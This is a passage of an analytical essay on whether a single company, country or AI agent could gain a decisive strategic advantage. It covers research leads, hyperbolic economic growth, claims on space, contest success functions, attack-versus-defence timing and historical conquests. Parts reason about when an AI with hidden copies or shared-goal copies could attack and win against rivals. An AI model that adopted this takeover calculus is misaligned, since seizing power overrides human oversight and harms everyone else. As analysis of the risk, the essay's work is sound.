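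Kokotajlo guesses that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research would "probably be enough" for a decisive advantage, if one company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Leaks would raise the share a leader needs, since a stolen idea no longer counts towards its lead.

Time may not be the right measure, though. A reader asked whether the power to take over might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". If thirty years at 100 ideas a year and three years at 1,000 a year are equally decisive, the leader needs 3,000 secret ideas either way. A leader that goes from 100 secret ideas to 400 has lost more than half its lead in time, yet it is closer to 3,000. The retraction therefore removes the reason to think that an ordinary lead becomes decisive just because the world speeds up. A leader that keeps adding to its secrets could still gain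 a decisive lead, but it would take longer.

The review also mentions that Christiano thought a major world power could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but had doubts about companies. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not have to fight the American government if the company's technology helped it gain control of that government through lobbying and activism.

### Are the leaders pulling apart?

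Whether a developer's lead grows or shrinks depends largely on whether a speed-up at one company spreads to the others. Suppose one developer is six months behind another, and the leader's pace doubles. If the follower's pace doubles too, it can cover the same ground in three months, which halves the lead. If the follower's pace stays the same, then after a year the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower only one, so the gap has grown to eighteen months.

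Some speed-ups have clearly spread among companies. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with the leading companies' greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Methods that several companies adopt speed up progress for all of them, rather than for one alone.

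The more recent speed-up may be less evenly shared. METR's main measure puts Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. This difference is weak evidence that any one company is breaking away. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's other possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. A company can also accelerate more than its rivals because it started behind them.

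The evidence is better for a gap between the leading companies and everyone who depends on what they release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic's stronger unreleased models rule out the view that its progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

Unreleased models also make it hard to tell how many months outsiders are behind. Open-weight models limit this gap because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Suppose an open-weight model matches a company's best product six months after the product's release. If the company had used the product internally for three months before releasing it, the real gap is nine months, and for the first three only the company could use the model to do research.

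This advantage grows as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is a rough measure, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it and people still supervised the work. In another internal test, Claude's judgement about the next step at difficult points in real research sessions held up against the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

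Research by a secret model is in-house progress in Kokotajlo's sense as long as the company keeps the results to itself, which Anthropic seems to be trying to do. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But its rivals also use their own models for research, as OpenAI's figures on internal coding show, and benefit from the same kind of secrecy.

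Nobody outside these companies knows each one's share of all progress. If five equally productive companies made all of the progress and published nothing, each would have 20 per cent, less than the 30 per cent that Kokotajlo thought would probably be enough. A government that merged two of them would have 40 per cent.

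## Could one agent outgrow the rest by trade and investment alone?

An agent could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by producing more than everyone else. This is the hardest case for negotiated boundaries, because the agent breaks none of them while it grows. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the country that leads in AI could end up with more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He calls the analysis speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

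### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy's size does not affect its growth rate. If two economies both grow by 2 per cent a year and one starts twice as large, it stays twice as large.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more robots and chips, which would act as extra workers and produce more output. Some of them would do research, so each generation of robots would also be more productive than the last. Davidson represents this as hyperbolic growth:

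Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k = 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 40 years the larger has grown to 10 and the smaller to 1.7, and after 49 years they have reached 100 and 2. The larger one's share of their combined output rises from 67 per cent at the start to 86 per cent after 40 years and 98 per cent after 49. If both had grown by a steady 2 per cent a year, they would have reached 5.3 and 2.6 after 49 years, and the larger one's share would still be 67 per cent.

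The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth until some resource runs out. Davidson's argument requires much less growth. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, and grows by 3 per cent a year, is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 128 times as large.

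Most economists do not expect growth to speed up like this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. The median respondent in each expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, which would double it in 28 years. But people who doubt that AI will soon do all physical work have no reason to forecast hyperbolic growth, so the survey is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did.

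Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even with the production methods of 2017. The estimate uses American government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The first doubling of total production would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder assumes no new technology, which makes the growth exponential. A larger economy would therefore grow no faster in percentage terms than a smaller one, but a country that started two years before an otherwise equal rival would have four times the rival's output.

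### Half of the world's output

Because countries trade, growth depends more on the size of a trading bloc than on the size of any one country. The United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other countries, with 75 per cent, could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A country or bloc with less than half also has little bargaining power, because its share would shrink towards zero without a deal. The others therefore have no reason to offer terms that raise its share.

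A country might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70 per cent. This is a loose comparison, since Britain started from 1 per cent and took four centuries. By Davidson's figures, the United States and its allies already produce about 50.5 per cent between them, so the bloc would lose its majority if Britain left.

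However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other countries. Davidson replies that a leader could accept a temporary loss from ending trade. If output doubles every few months or weeks, a short setback would matter little compared with gaining dominance. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to get a deal that preserves its lead.

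This reply assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. Suppose the leader has 60 units of output and the others 40. If the leader's output falls to a quarter and the others' only to a half, the leader has 15 and the others 20, and the others are now on course to outgrow it.

### Copying the leader

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Countries such as Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had developed. AI spreads in similar ways. Just by announcing o1, an early reasoning model, OpenAI made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model a company sells access to, and they can take robots apart to learn how to copy them.

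The leader's own companies would also spread its technology because they profit from doing so. An American AI company may have plenty of AI workers but few factories, while Germany has factories and people who know how to run them. If the company sells its AI's advice to German manufacturers, the new robots are built in Germany and build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, and its companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

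Davidson therefore thinks that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, but a more likely case is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Governments have already restricted more than chips on occasion. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States briefly put export controls on the model because of its hacking abilities, according to Binder.

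Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed that a leading project would need much effort to stop its technology from spreading. He argued that once AIs replace the project's human staff, rivals have no employees to bribe or recruit as spies, and AIs are easier than people to keep from leaking secrets. Rivals' human engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace, their copy would be obsolete before they finished it.

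Davidson agreed that spying would decline but doubted that it had ever been the main way technology spread, compared with selling and publishing. He argued that the copiers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying a finished product at least as much as inventing one. Kokotajlo answered that during a very fast takeoff, an AI six months behind would be far too weak to copy the leader's products. Davidson agreed this was plausible but expected the leader's AI to stop improving so quickly at some point. The followers would then catch up in software and might still have years to copy the machines.

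The disagreement is largely about whether factories can multiply before the followers' AI catches up. Binder's estimates support Davidson's view. If industrial output doubles once a year, a six-month head start makes the leader only 1.4 times as large as an otherwise equal rival. For Kokotajlo to be right, new technology would have to make factories multiply several times faster than that.

### Splitting the winners

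A bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for some of its members to leave the others behind later. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If people foresee this, they may prefer that no bloc forms.

Davidson lists several reasons why this might not stop them. People stage coups even though a coup invites the next one, and members of a bloc might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Two other reasons seem stronger to Davidson. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. A single AI agent would have even less to fear, as long as its copies keep the same goals.

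### Saving more than everyone else

An agent below half could still outgrow the rest by consuming less. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that once machines can replace all labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start out wealthy, save the most and invest for the long run. In the past, as capital accumulated, it earned less and wages rose, because extra tools are of limited use without extra workers. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiply.

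By Binder's figures, an automated economy that reinvests all of its output doubles every 12 months, and one that reinvests half doubles every 20. Suppose an agent owns a tenth of the world's automated industry and reinvests everything, while the others reinvest half. The agent's holdings then double relative to theirs every 30 months, and after about eight years it owns as much as all of them together. The others can keep up only by consuming less and reinvesting more, because the agent's growth doesn't depend on secret technology that they could copy. Binder thinks competition would push countries and companies to do that.

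Full automation would also remove the main source of catch-up growth. Poor countries have grown quickly because imported machines made their underused workers more productive. If production no longer depends on workers, *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that countries' relative incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person.

### Claiming the solar system

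Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. An agent that claimed most of the rest could become far richer than everyone on Earth without taking anything anyone owns. Davidson is unsure whether this could widen a moderate lead. A country with 60 per cent of world output might claim 60 per cent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged.

Even then, the claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country produces 90 per cent of world output because it has better technology. Eventually it runs out of useful things to invent, and the others catch up. But if it owns 90 per cent of the solar system's energy by then, they still won't have an equal share, even with the same technology.

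*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a small lead in space could also grow. It considers a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the sun, in which the first panels power machines that mine asteroids and build more panels. In one example, somebody starts a swarm with $500 million. A rival that starts four years later would need $40 billion to catch up, because the first swarm has grown 80-fold. If the rival also starts with $500 million, and both swarms grow at the same rate until no sunlight is left to claim, the first ends up with almost 99 per cent of it.

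The author estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, a personal judgement based partly on unpublished modelling. One reader objected that rivals with the same technology would not wait even a year. In another comment, Davidson suspected that growth on Earth would decide the matter before anyone built a swarm.

The first arrival might also try to shut the others out by filling low orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that about a million tons, in the worst mix of sizes and heights, would make ordinary launches unworkable without better protection. Human-made objects now in orbit total almost 15,000 tons. Shielding might protect launches from even a large cloud of debris, and nobody could put thousands of tons of it into orbit quickly or in secret. Blocking launches this way would also break any sensible boundary, so it falls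 outside lawful growth.

### A single company

Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating its research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips. This would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another company caught up.

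The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, far too much for the company to buy. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before its monopoly ends. It would finish with $512 trillion if they doubled every month, but $1.7 trillion if they doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. Davidson later thought the company's chances were better than this suggests, because its AI might improve a great deal before the nine months begin, but still thought it would probably not succeed.

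Robot production has so far grown much more slowly than the company would need. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the doubling time between 2022 and 2025 at six months for humanoid robots and about eight years for robotic arms. The humanoid figure is less reliable because manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing.

AI companies' sales have grown faster. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter of 2026, but warns against extrapolating this to the whole year. Even that extrapolation gives only about $800 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up. But its government could stop the company, and would have strong reasons to as the company's factories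 became a potential source of military power.

### Rules against growing too large

Most negotiated boundaries limit what agents do to one another, so they don't stop an agent from growing rich through honest trade. They even protect that agent, because they forbid the others from seizing its factories while they still can. *Dos Capital*, a reply to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out that unlimited accumulation depends on everyone respecting property at any scale, indefinitely. Agents that want to prevent such accumulation would also have to agree on limits on how large any one agent can grow.

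Antitrust law already does something like this to companies. A court could stop an AI company from buying its rivals or most of the world's chips, which would prevent the monopoly that Davidson's company needs. But large antitrust cases usually take years, and that company needs only nine months. No court has similar power over the United States or China.

Taxes could slow an agent down, but they would have to be very high to make much difference. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an economy in which AI systems produce most of the value and also absorb much of it. In a simple model, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. This tax is meant to balance human consumption now against growth later, not to limit anyone's power. If only the agent that reinvests everything had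 to pay it, that agent would catch up with the others after about nine years instead of eight. To keep its share from growing at all, the tax would have to take about 24 per cent of its capital every year.

The tax would also have to apply everywhere. *Capital in the 22nd Century* presents a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or capital income, as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Binder explains that local rules fail because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere. If one American state bans the robots, the factories move to another, and any country that allows the robots becomes vastly richer within a few years.

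Conditions on trade are easier to enforce because the leader needs something from the others. The others could require the leader to license its technology, build factories in their territory that they can tax, or stay below a certain size. *How to make the future better* suggests that democratic countries other than the United States build up their role in making chips, which would help them keep that leverage. The conditions stop working once the leader can do without the others, and it may prefer to do without them once it produces more than half of world output.

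A cap on each owner's share of the world's computing power could take effect earlier, since an agent needs chips before it can run many AIs, and large data centres are hard to hide. But better software gets more out of the same chips, and a cap on computing does not limit robots or land. Korinek and Lockwood would delay taxes on computing power and robots until AI dominates the economy, because earlier taxes would discourage investment. Such measures would have to start before then to limit an agent's power.

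The rules for space are weak. The Outer Space Treaty bans countries from appropriating territory there, but Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the ban covers private owners and extracted materials. American law permits asteroid mining. According to *Governing Outer Space* (2025), there is currently no viable way to turn even widely accepted norms into binding law, and no spacefaring nation would accept supervision by a higher authority.

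Giving everyone a share of space would not be enough if people could sell their shares. When Russia privatised its state companies, ordinary people received vouchers, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* therefore proposes banning the sale of shares, or handing out resources in stages so that whoever is rich early cannot claim everything.

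Someone also has to enforce the limits on the strongest party. *AI 2040*, a critique of a scenario of the same name, objects to a deal in which the rules on AI training depend on a "majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". Under that rule, an agent that had outgrown the rest could outvote them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a superintelligent enforcer for each settled star system, which would protect property and prevent catastrophes but otherwise leave people alone. The enforcer would need a decisive strategic advantage to do this, so people would be choosing a dominant agent to avoid the risk of another one emerging. The proposal's authors would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the enforcer would stick to its narrow task.

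Any limit would have to be in force before the leader passes half of the total, and there is little warning when growth is hyperbolic. With k = 0.01, a leader that starts at 1.1 against 0.9 for everyone else has 55 per cent of the total. Its share rises to 60 per cent over the first fifty years, which might not alarm anyone, and then to 96 per cent over the next forty.

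## How much stronger must an agent be to defeat everyone else?

An agent that produces 96 per cent of the world's output has 24 times as much as everyone else combined, but it could still lose a war against them. Its chances depend on how reliably superior force brings victory. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns the forces of two sides into each side's chance of winning. The most common one goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock:

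p = A^m/(A^m + B^m)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, A and B are the two sides' forces, and m measures how decisive superior force is. Equal forces each win half the time whatever m is, but when one side is stronger, its chance of winning depends heavily on m.

| m | Chance of winning with twice the force | Chance with ten times the force | Advantage needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
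| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 9,801 times |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 99 times |
| 3 | 89% | 99.9% | 4.6 times |

So the lead an agent needs for a decisive advantage depends on m. A trader facing nine others would need to be about 42 times as strong as each of them to have a 99 per cent chance of winning at m = 3, and 891 times as strong at m = 1.

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain m as a measure of noise. If weather, luck and blunders decide most battles, m is low, and at zero the outcome is pure chance. As m grows without limit, the larger force always wins. The formula can also give defenders an advantage by multiplying their term by a constant. If that constant is 3, the strength an attacker needs for a 99 per cent chance of winning rises from 4.6 to 6.7 times the defender's at m = 3, and from 99 to 297 times at m = 1.

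### Ratios, differences and real battles

In Tullock's formula only the ratio of forces matters, so 10 against 1 is the same as 1,000 against 100. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the difference matters:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(B − A)))

Here k plays the role of m. Hirshleifer thought this version suited wars in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired. A side that doesn't fight at all still keeps something, because finding and carrying off all the spoils takes the winner effort.

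The choice of formula matters a great deal when everyone is growing. Suppose one agent has 60 units of force, the rest have 40, and k = 0.04. The agent wins 69 per cent of the time. If both sides then grow tenfold, the agent's chance is unchanged under Tullock's formula but rises above 99.9 per cent under Hirshleifer's. Under Hirshleifer's formula, an agent could therefore gain a decisive lead without growing faster than the others. There is some evidence against Hirshleifer's version. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, tested a formula that includes both versions as special cases, and Jia and Skaperdas report that Tullock's version fitted the battles of seventeenth-century Europe.

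Battle records also show that "force" depends on much besides numbers. Jia and Skaperdas summarise an analysis by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27, better intelligence about the enemy by 26, better logistics by 20 and surprise by 14. Numbers helped too, but better technology had no significant effect. The historians who scored these factors knew who had won, which may have inflated the scores for leadership and morale. Most of the armies also fought opponents with weapons of the same era, so the data can't show what a thirty-year lead in technology would do. Still, a more capable AI might plan, gather intelligence and manage logistics better even with ordinary weapons.

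### Hirshleifer's world without a ruler

The winner of one battle can use what it gains to fight the next, so a single battle is only part of the problem. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when a balance can last among agents who have no ruler and can seize one another's resources. In his model, each agent divides its resources between production, which earns it income, and fighting, which determines its share of the resources.

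Suppose two agents hold 55 and 45 per cent of the resources, and each spends the same fraction on fighting. After each round, each agent's share of the resources equals its chance of winning under Tullock's formula. If m = 2, the larger agent's share rises from 55 per cent to 60, 69, 83, 96 and then 99.8. If m = 1, it stays at 55. If m = 0.5, it falls to 52.5 per cent, then to 51, and continues towards 50. Small advantages fade only if m is below 1, which is Hirshleifer's first condition for a lasting balance.

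The second condition is that everyone has enough income to survive. When the shares stop changing, they satisfy

R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1 − m))

where R is an agent's resources and f is the fraction it spends on fighting. At m = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so an agent that fights 10 per cent harder than its rival ends up with 10 per cent more resources. At m = 0.9 the exponent is 9, and the same effort gives it 2.4 times as much. Each agent therefore has more reason to fight as m approaches 1.

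In the simplest version, with two equal agents whose income is proportional to what they put into production, each spends m/(2 − m) of its resources on fighting. That is a third at m = 0.5, half at m = 2/3 and 82 per cent at m = 0.9. If an agent needs 30 per cent of its resources to stay alive, the balance fails once m passes 0.82, well before the first condition fails. The share spent on fighting rises with the number of agents. With ten equal agents and m = 2/3, it is 64 per cent.

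When either condition fails, Hirshleifer expects anarchy to give way to "amorphy", a formless struggle in which nobody holds anything for long, or to a more organised system such as a hierarchy. Hirshleifer (2000) concludes in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless m is fairly low. In a model by Papazyan (2026), lineages of players accumulate power, which helps them win later conflicts. When the society is large and competition is unchecked, power in this model usually ends up with a few lineages. Such an oligarchy would still be multipolar, but most agents would have no part in the balance of power.

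A balance of power may be more stable between groups than between single agents. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, changed Hirshleifer's model so that each side consists of many members with their own interests, and found that the balance could survive even with m above 1. Members of a group are tempted to let others do the fighting, so the group fights less than a single agent would. This is somewhat reassuring for a world of states and companies, but less so if each side is one AI whose copies share the same goals, since those copies have no reason to leave the fighting to one another.

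A large economy doesn't automatically make an agent strong in these models. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, considers two countries that fight over everything they produce. The more productive country gives up more output for each weapon it builds, so it builds fewer. If it is ten times as productive as its rival and m = 1, it builds about a third as many weapons and wins only 24 per cent of the time. Skaperdas gives the example of nomads from Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer, settled states. The result depends on special assumptions, including that the richer country is no better at making weapons, which fits AI badly. Robots that build other robots efficiently could probably build weapons efficiently too.

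Hirshleifer's agents also never agree to stop fighting, which is the main thing that negotiated boundaries are supposed to add. Skaperdas allows a peaceful division, but each side's share follows its odds of winning a fight, as in the bargaining model of war, so the weaker side gets very little when m is high.

### What might AI do to m?

Nobody has measured m for conflicts among AI agents, and there are arguments for both higher and lower values. Skaperdas thinks that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe. AI could continue that trend, because a commander with better information and thousands of simulated battles to learn from would make fewer of the mistakes that let weaker armies win.

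Jia and Skaperdas describe another way to understand the formula, in which each side makes many independent attempts and only its best one counts. If doubling the computing power allows twice as many attempts of the same quality, m is exactly 1, which is the boundary of Hirshleifer's first condition. If the extra computing power also makes each attempt better, m is above 1. Searching for flaws in software looks like this kind of contest, particularly when one flaw gives access to every machine that runs the same program.

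An AI that keeps hidden copies of itself in many places could survive a defeat that would destroy an army. Hirshleifer proposed the difference formula for conflicts in which the losing side can survive. Even in such conflicts, better weapons don't necessarily bring peace. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war. It identifies advances in weaponry as an important cause of conflict and, less often, of its end.

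I think these arguments suggest that m is above 1 in software and leave its value open elsewhere, but this is a guess about technology that does not exist yet.

### A race between attack and defence

Contest success functions compare forces at one moment. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think timing matters more when the first powerful AI can act before the second is ready. In their model, an attack permanently disables any agent without a defence in place, and a finished defence stops every attack. They took this all-or-nothing picture from computer security, where an intruder either gets in or doesn't.

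The model has four times: takeoff time, attack time, defence time, and the lag between the start of the first agent's takeoff and the start of the second's. The first agent can attack once it has gone through takeoff and prepared its attack. The second is safe once it has waited out the lag, gone through takeoff and prepared its defence. The first agent therefore wins if

takeoff + attack time < lag + takeoff + defence time

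Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, the second agent is 15 days behind the first, and an attack takes 30 days to prepare while a defence takes 3. The first agent can attack on day 130, but the second has its defence ready on day 118. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, the dates are 1,030 and 1,018, so the defence is still ready 12 days before the attack.

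This contradicts Bostrom's view that a short takeoff favours the leader, but only because the model gives both agents the same takeoff time and leaves out how capable each one is when they meet. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff time would matter again if the chance of winning depended on relative capability, as it does in a contest success function. A faster takeoff may also shorten the lag because, as Kokotajlo found, a given lead in ideas amounts to less time when the whole field speeds up.

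Nobody knows the three remaining times, so the philosophers use probabilities. The first agent is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In their main example, the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days, and defence takes about half as long as attack. They assign a 90 per cent chance to the lag being the longest of the three and a 2 per cent chance to the defence time being the longest. The first agent wins in both cases. In the remaining 8 per cent, attack takes longest and either side might win, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 per cent.

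In a contrasting example, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, so the defence is ready 12 units before the attack on average. The standard deviations are only 3, 3 and 1, so the first agent wins about 0.3 per cent of the time.

The numbers are illustrative, and the second result depends on knowing the times very precisely. If the standard deviation of the attack time is 15 instead of 3, the first agent's chance rises from 0.3 per cent to about 22 per cent. If the average lag is 27 instead of 15, the chance is one half. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give reasons to expect a fairly high chance of a unipolar outcome, mainly that attackers seem to have the advantage in computer security when both sides invest little.

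### Several agents, unsure who is first

In the simple model, the first agent attacks and the second defends. Letting each agent choose whether to attack or defend changes little. The second agent could attack, but it would succeed only if its lag and attack time together were shorter than the first agent's defence time. It would also leave itself open to the first agent's attack, which would come sooner.

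Uncertainty about who is first makes a bigger difference. Suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. An attack is then sure to succeed if the first agent launches it and sure to fail if the second does. An agent that thinks it has an even chance of being first should therefore give its own attack only an even chance of success. Those odds and the risk that another agent is about to attack both favour defence.

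An attacker needs a larger advantage when it has more opponents, because it has to divide its resources and beat every one of them. With a 90 per cent chance of beating each of nine opponents, it has only a 39 per cent chance of beating them all if the results are independent. They might not be, because if all nine opponents run the same software, a method that works on one probably works on the rest.

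Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' abilities and their own rank. The bargaining model of war implies the opposite. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs can't make deals they would keep. If the AIs can make such deals, secrecy might do more harm than good.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

A few conquests seem to show that a tiny force with good enough technology can defeat an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 600 men, and two years later he held the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although an army of at least 40,000 was camped nearby. With m = 1, each of Pizarro's men would have to be worth about 240 Inca soldiers for his force to have even odds against that army.

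Steel swords, armour and horses gave the Spaniards a great advantage, but they won at Cajamarca mostly because surprise kept the Inca army, and with it nearly all of the empire's strength, out of the battle. Pizarro had invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town, and the emperor came with several thousand attendants, most of them lightly armed or unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them and killed thousands. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor and started a war between his sons, which Atahualpa had only just won. Many on the losing side then helped the Spaniards.

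Cortés fought the Aztecs twice, which makes it easier to separate the causes of his eventual victory. In 1520 they drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men, even though he already had cannon, horses, steel and some local allies. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. By the time he returned in 1521, smallpox had killed much of the city's population, including a new emperor, and tens of thousands of local soldiers had joined him. Spaniards made up at most a few per cent of the army that took the city.

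Disease can't explain every such conquest. Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca for Portugal in 1511 with about 1,200 men, although people in the region had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. With their superior ships and guns, the Portuguese took a chain of ports but conquered none of the large Asian empires. In southern Chile, epidemics spread among the Mapuche, but they learned to fight on horseback, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for about three centuries.

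Nobody can assign each cause a percentage of the credit, because each made the others more effective. Technology made the Spaniards worth having as allies, and Tlaxcala had not beaten the Aztecs before they arrived. But in Mexico the Spaniards' technology failed when they had too few allies, and allies supplied nearly all of the manpower. These cases don't show that a lead in weapons is enough for a few hundred people to beat millions.

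They do show a weakness in the formula, which treats the two sides' forces as fixed. An agent with 10 units of force against 90 has little chance of winning a direct fight at m = 3, but if half of the opposing force joins it, it has 55 against 45. The timing model does better in one respect, since the Aztecs had no time to copy European weapons before Cortés returned, but it leaves out his allies and his second attempt.

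Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same equipment, and only four survived.

### What a failed attack costs

An agent that might lose, as Narváez did, has to consider how bad failure would be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the value of attacking with the value of leaving the others alone. In the earlier example, where a successful revolt is worth 100 and the existing arrangement is worth 10, an agent needs a 10 per cent chance of winning if failure is worth 0, and a 91 per cent chance if failure is worth −900. If failure leaves it no worse off than before, any chance of winning is enough. They expect leaders to attack almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

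The agent must also estimate its chance of winning, which can be uncertain even with a large lead. Suppose it knows it is ten times as strong as everyone else together, but thinks m is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 3. Its overall chance of winning is 89 per cent, so it holds back if it requires a 91 per cent chance to attack. If it learned that m was 3, it would attack.

New weapons make it harder to estimate how much stronger an agent must be. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that an AI-designed weapon may need slow physical experiments and may still fail in its first real use. Tests would reduce this uncertainty but could also reveal the weapon to rivals.

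Uncertainty about rivals can also make an agent attack sooner. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an agent that can't see its rivals' progress has a strong incentive to use the first plan that looks nearly certain to work, because a better one may come too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that if capability grows at a steady or rising pace, the leader's chance of winning stays the same or improves with time. A leader that is sure of its position can therefore wait, but one that suspects a hidden rival is catching up may not think it safe to do so.

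## Would the weaker agents unite against the strongest?

A contest success function treats everyone except the leader as a single army. In practice, the others have to agree to fight and then stay together. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states usually manage this. In his theory, a state that grows much stronger than its neighbours alarms them, so they copy its methods, build up their own forces and ally against it. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), Waltz based the theory on Europe, where attempts at lasting domination had failed for a thousand years, but thought it held in every century.

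If Waltz is right, the ten traders may not need a rule against growing too large, because nine of them would unite out of fear before the tenth could beat them all.

### More than half of the resources

Niou and Ordeshook, in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, ask whether self-interest alone could produce such a balance. Each state in their model wants as many resources as it can get, and its resources are also its strength. The side with more resources always wins and divides what the losers had. States can also hand over resources to avoid an attack. No promise is binding, so a state with more than half of all resources can absorb the rest.

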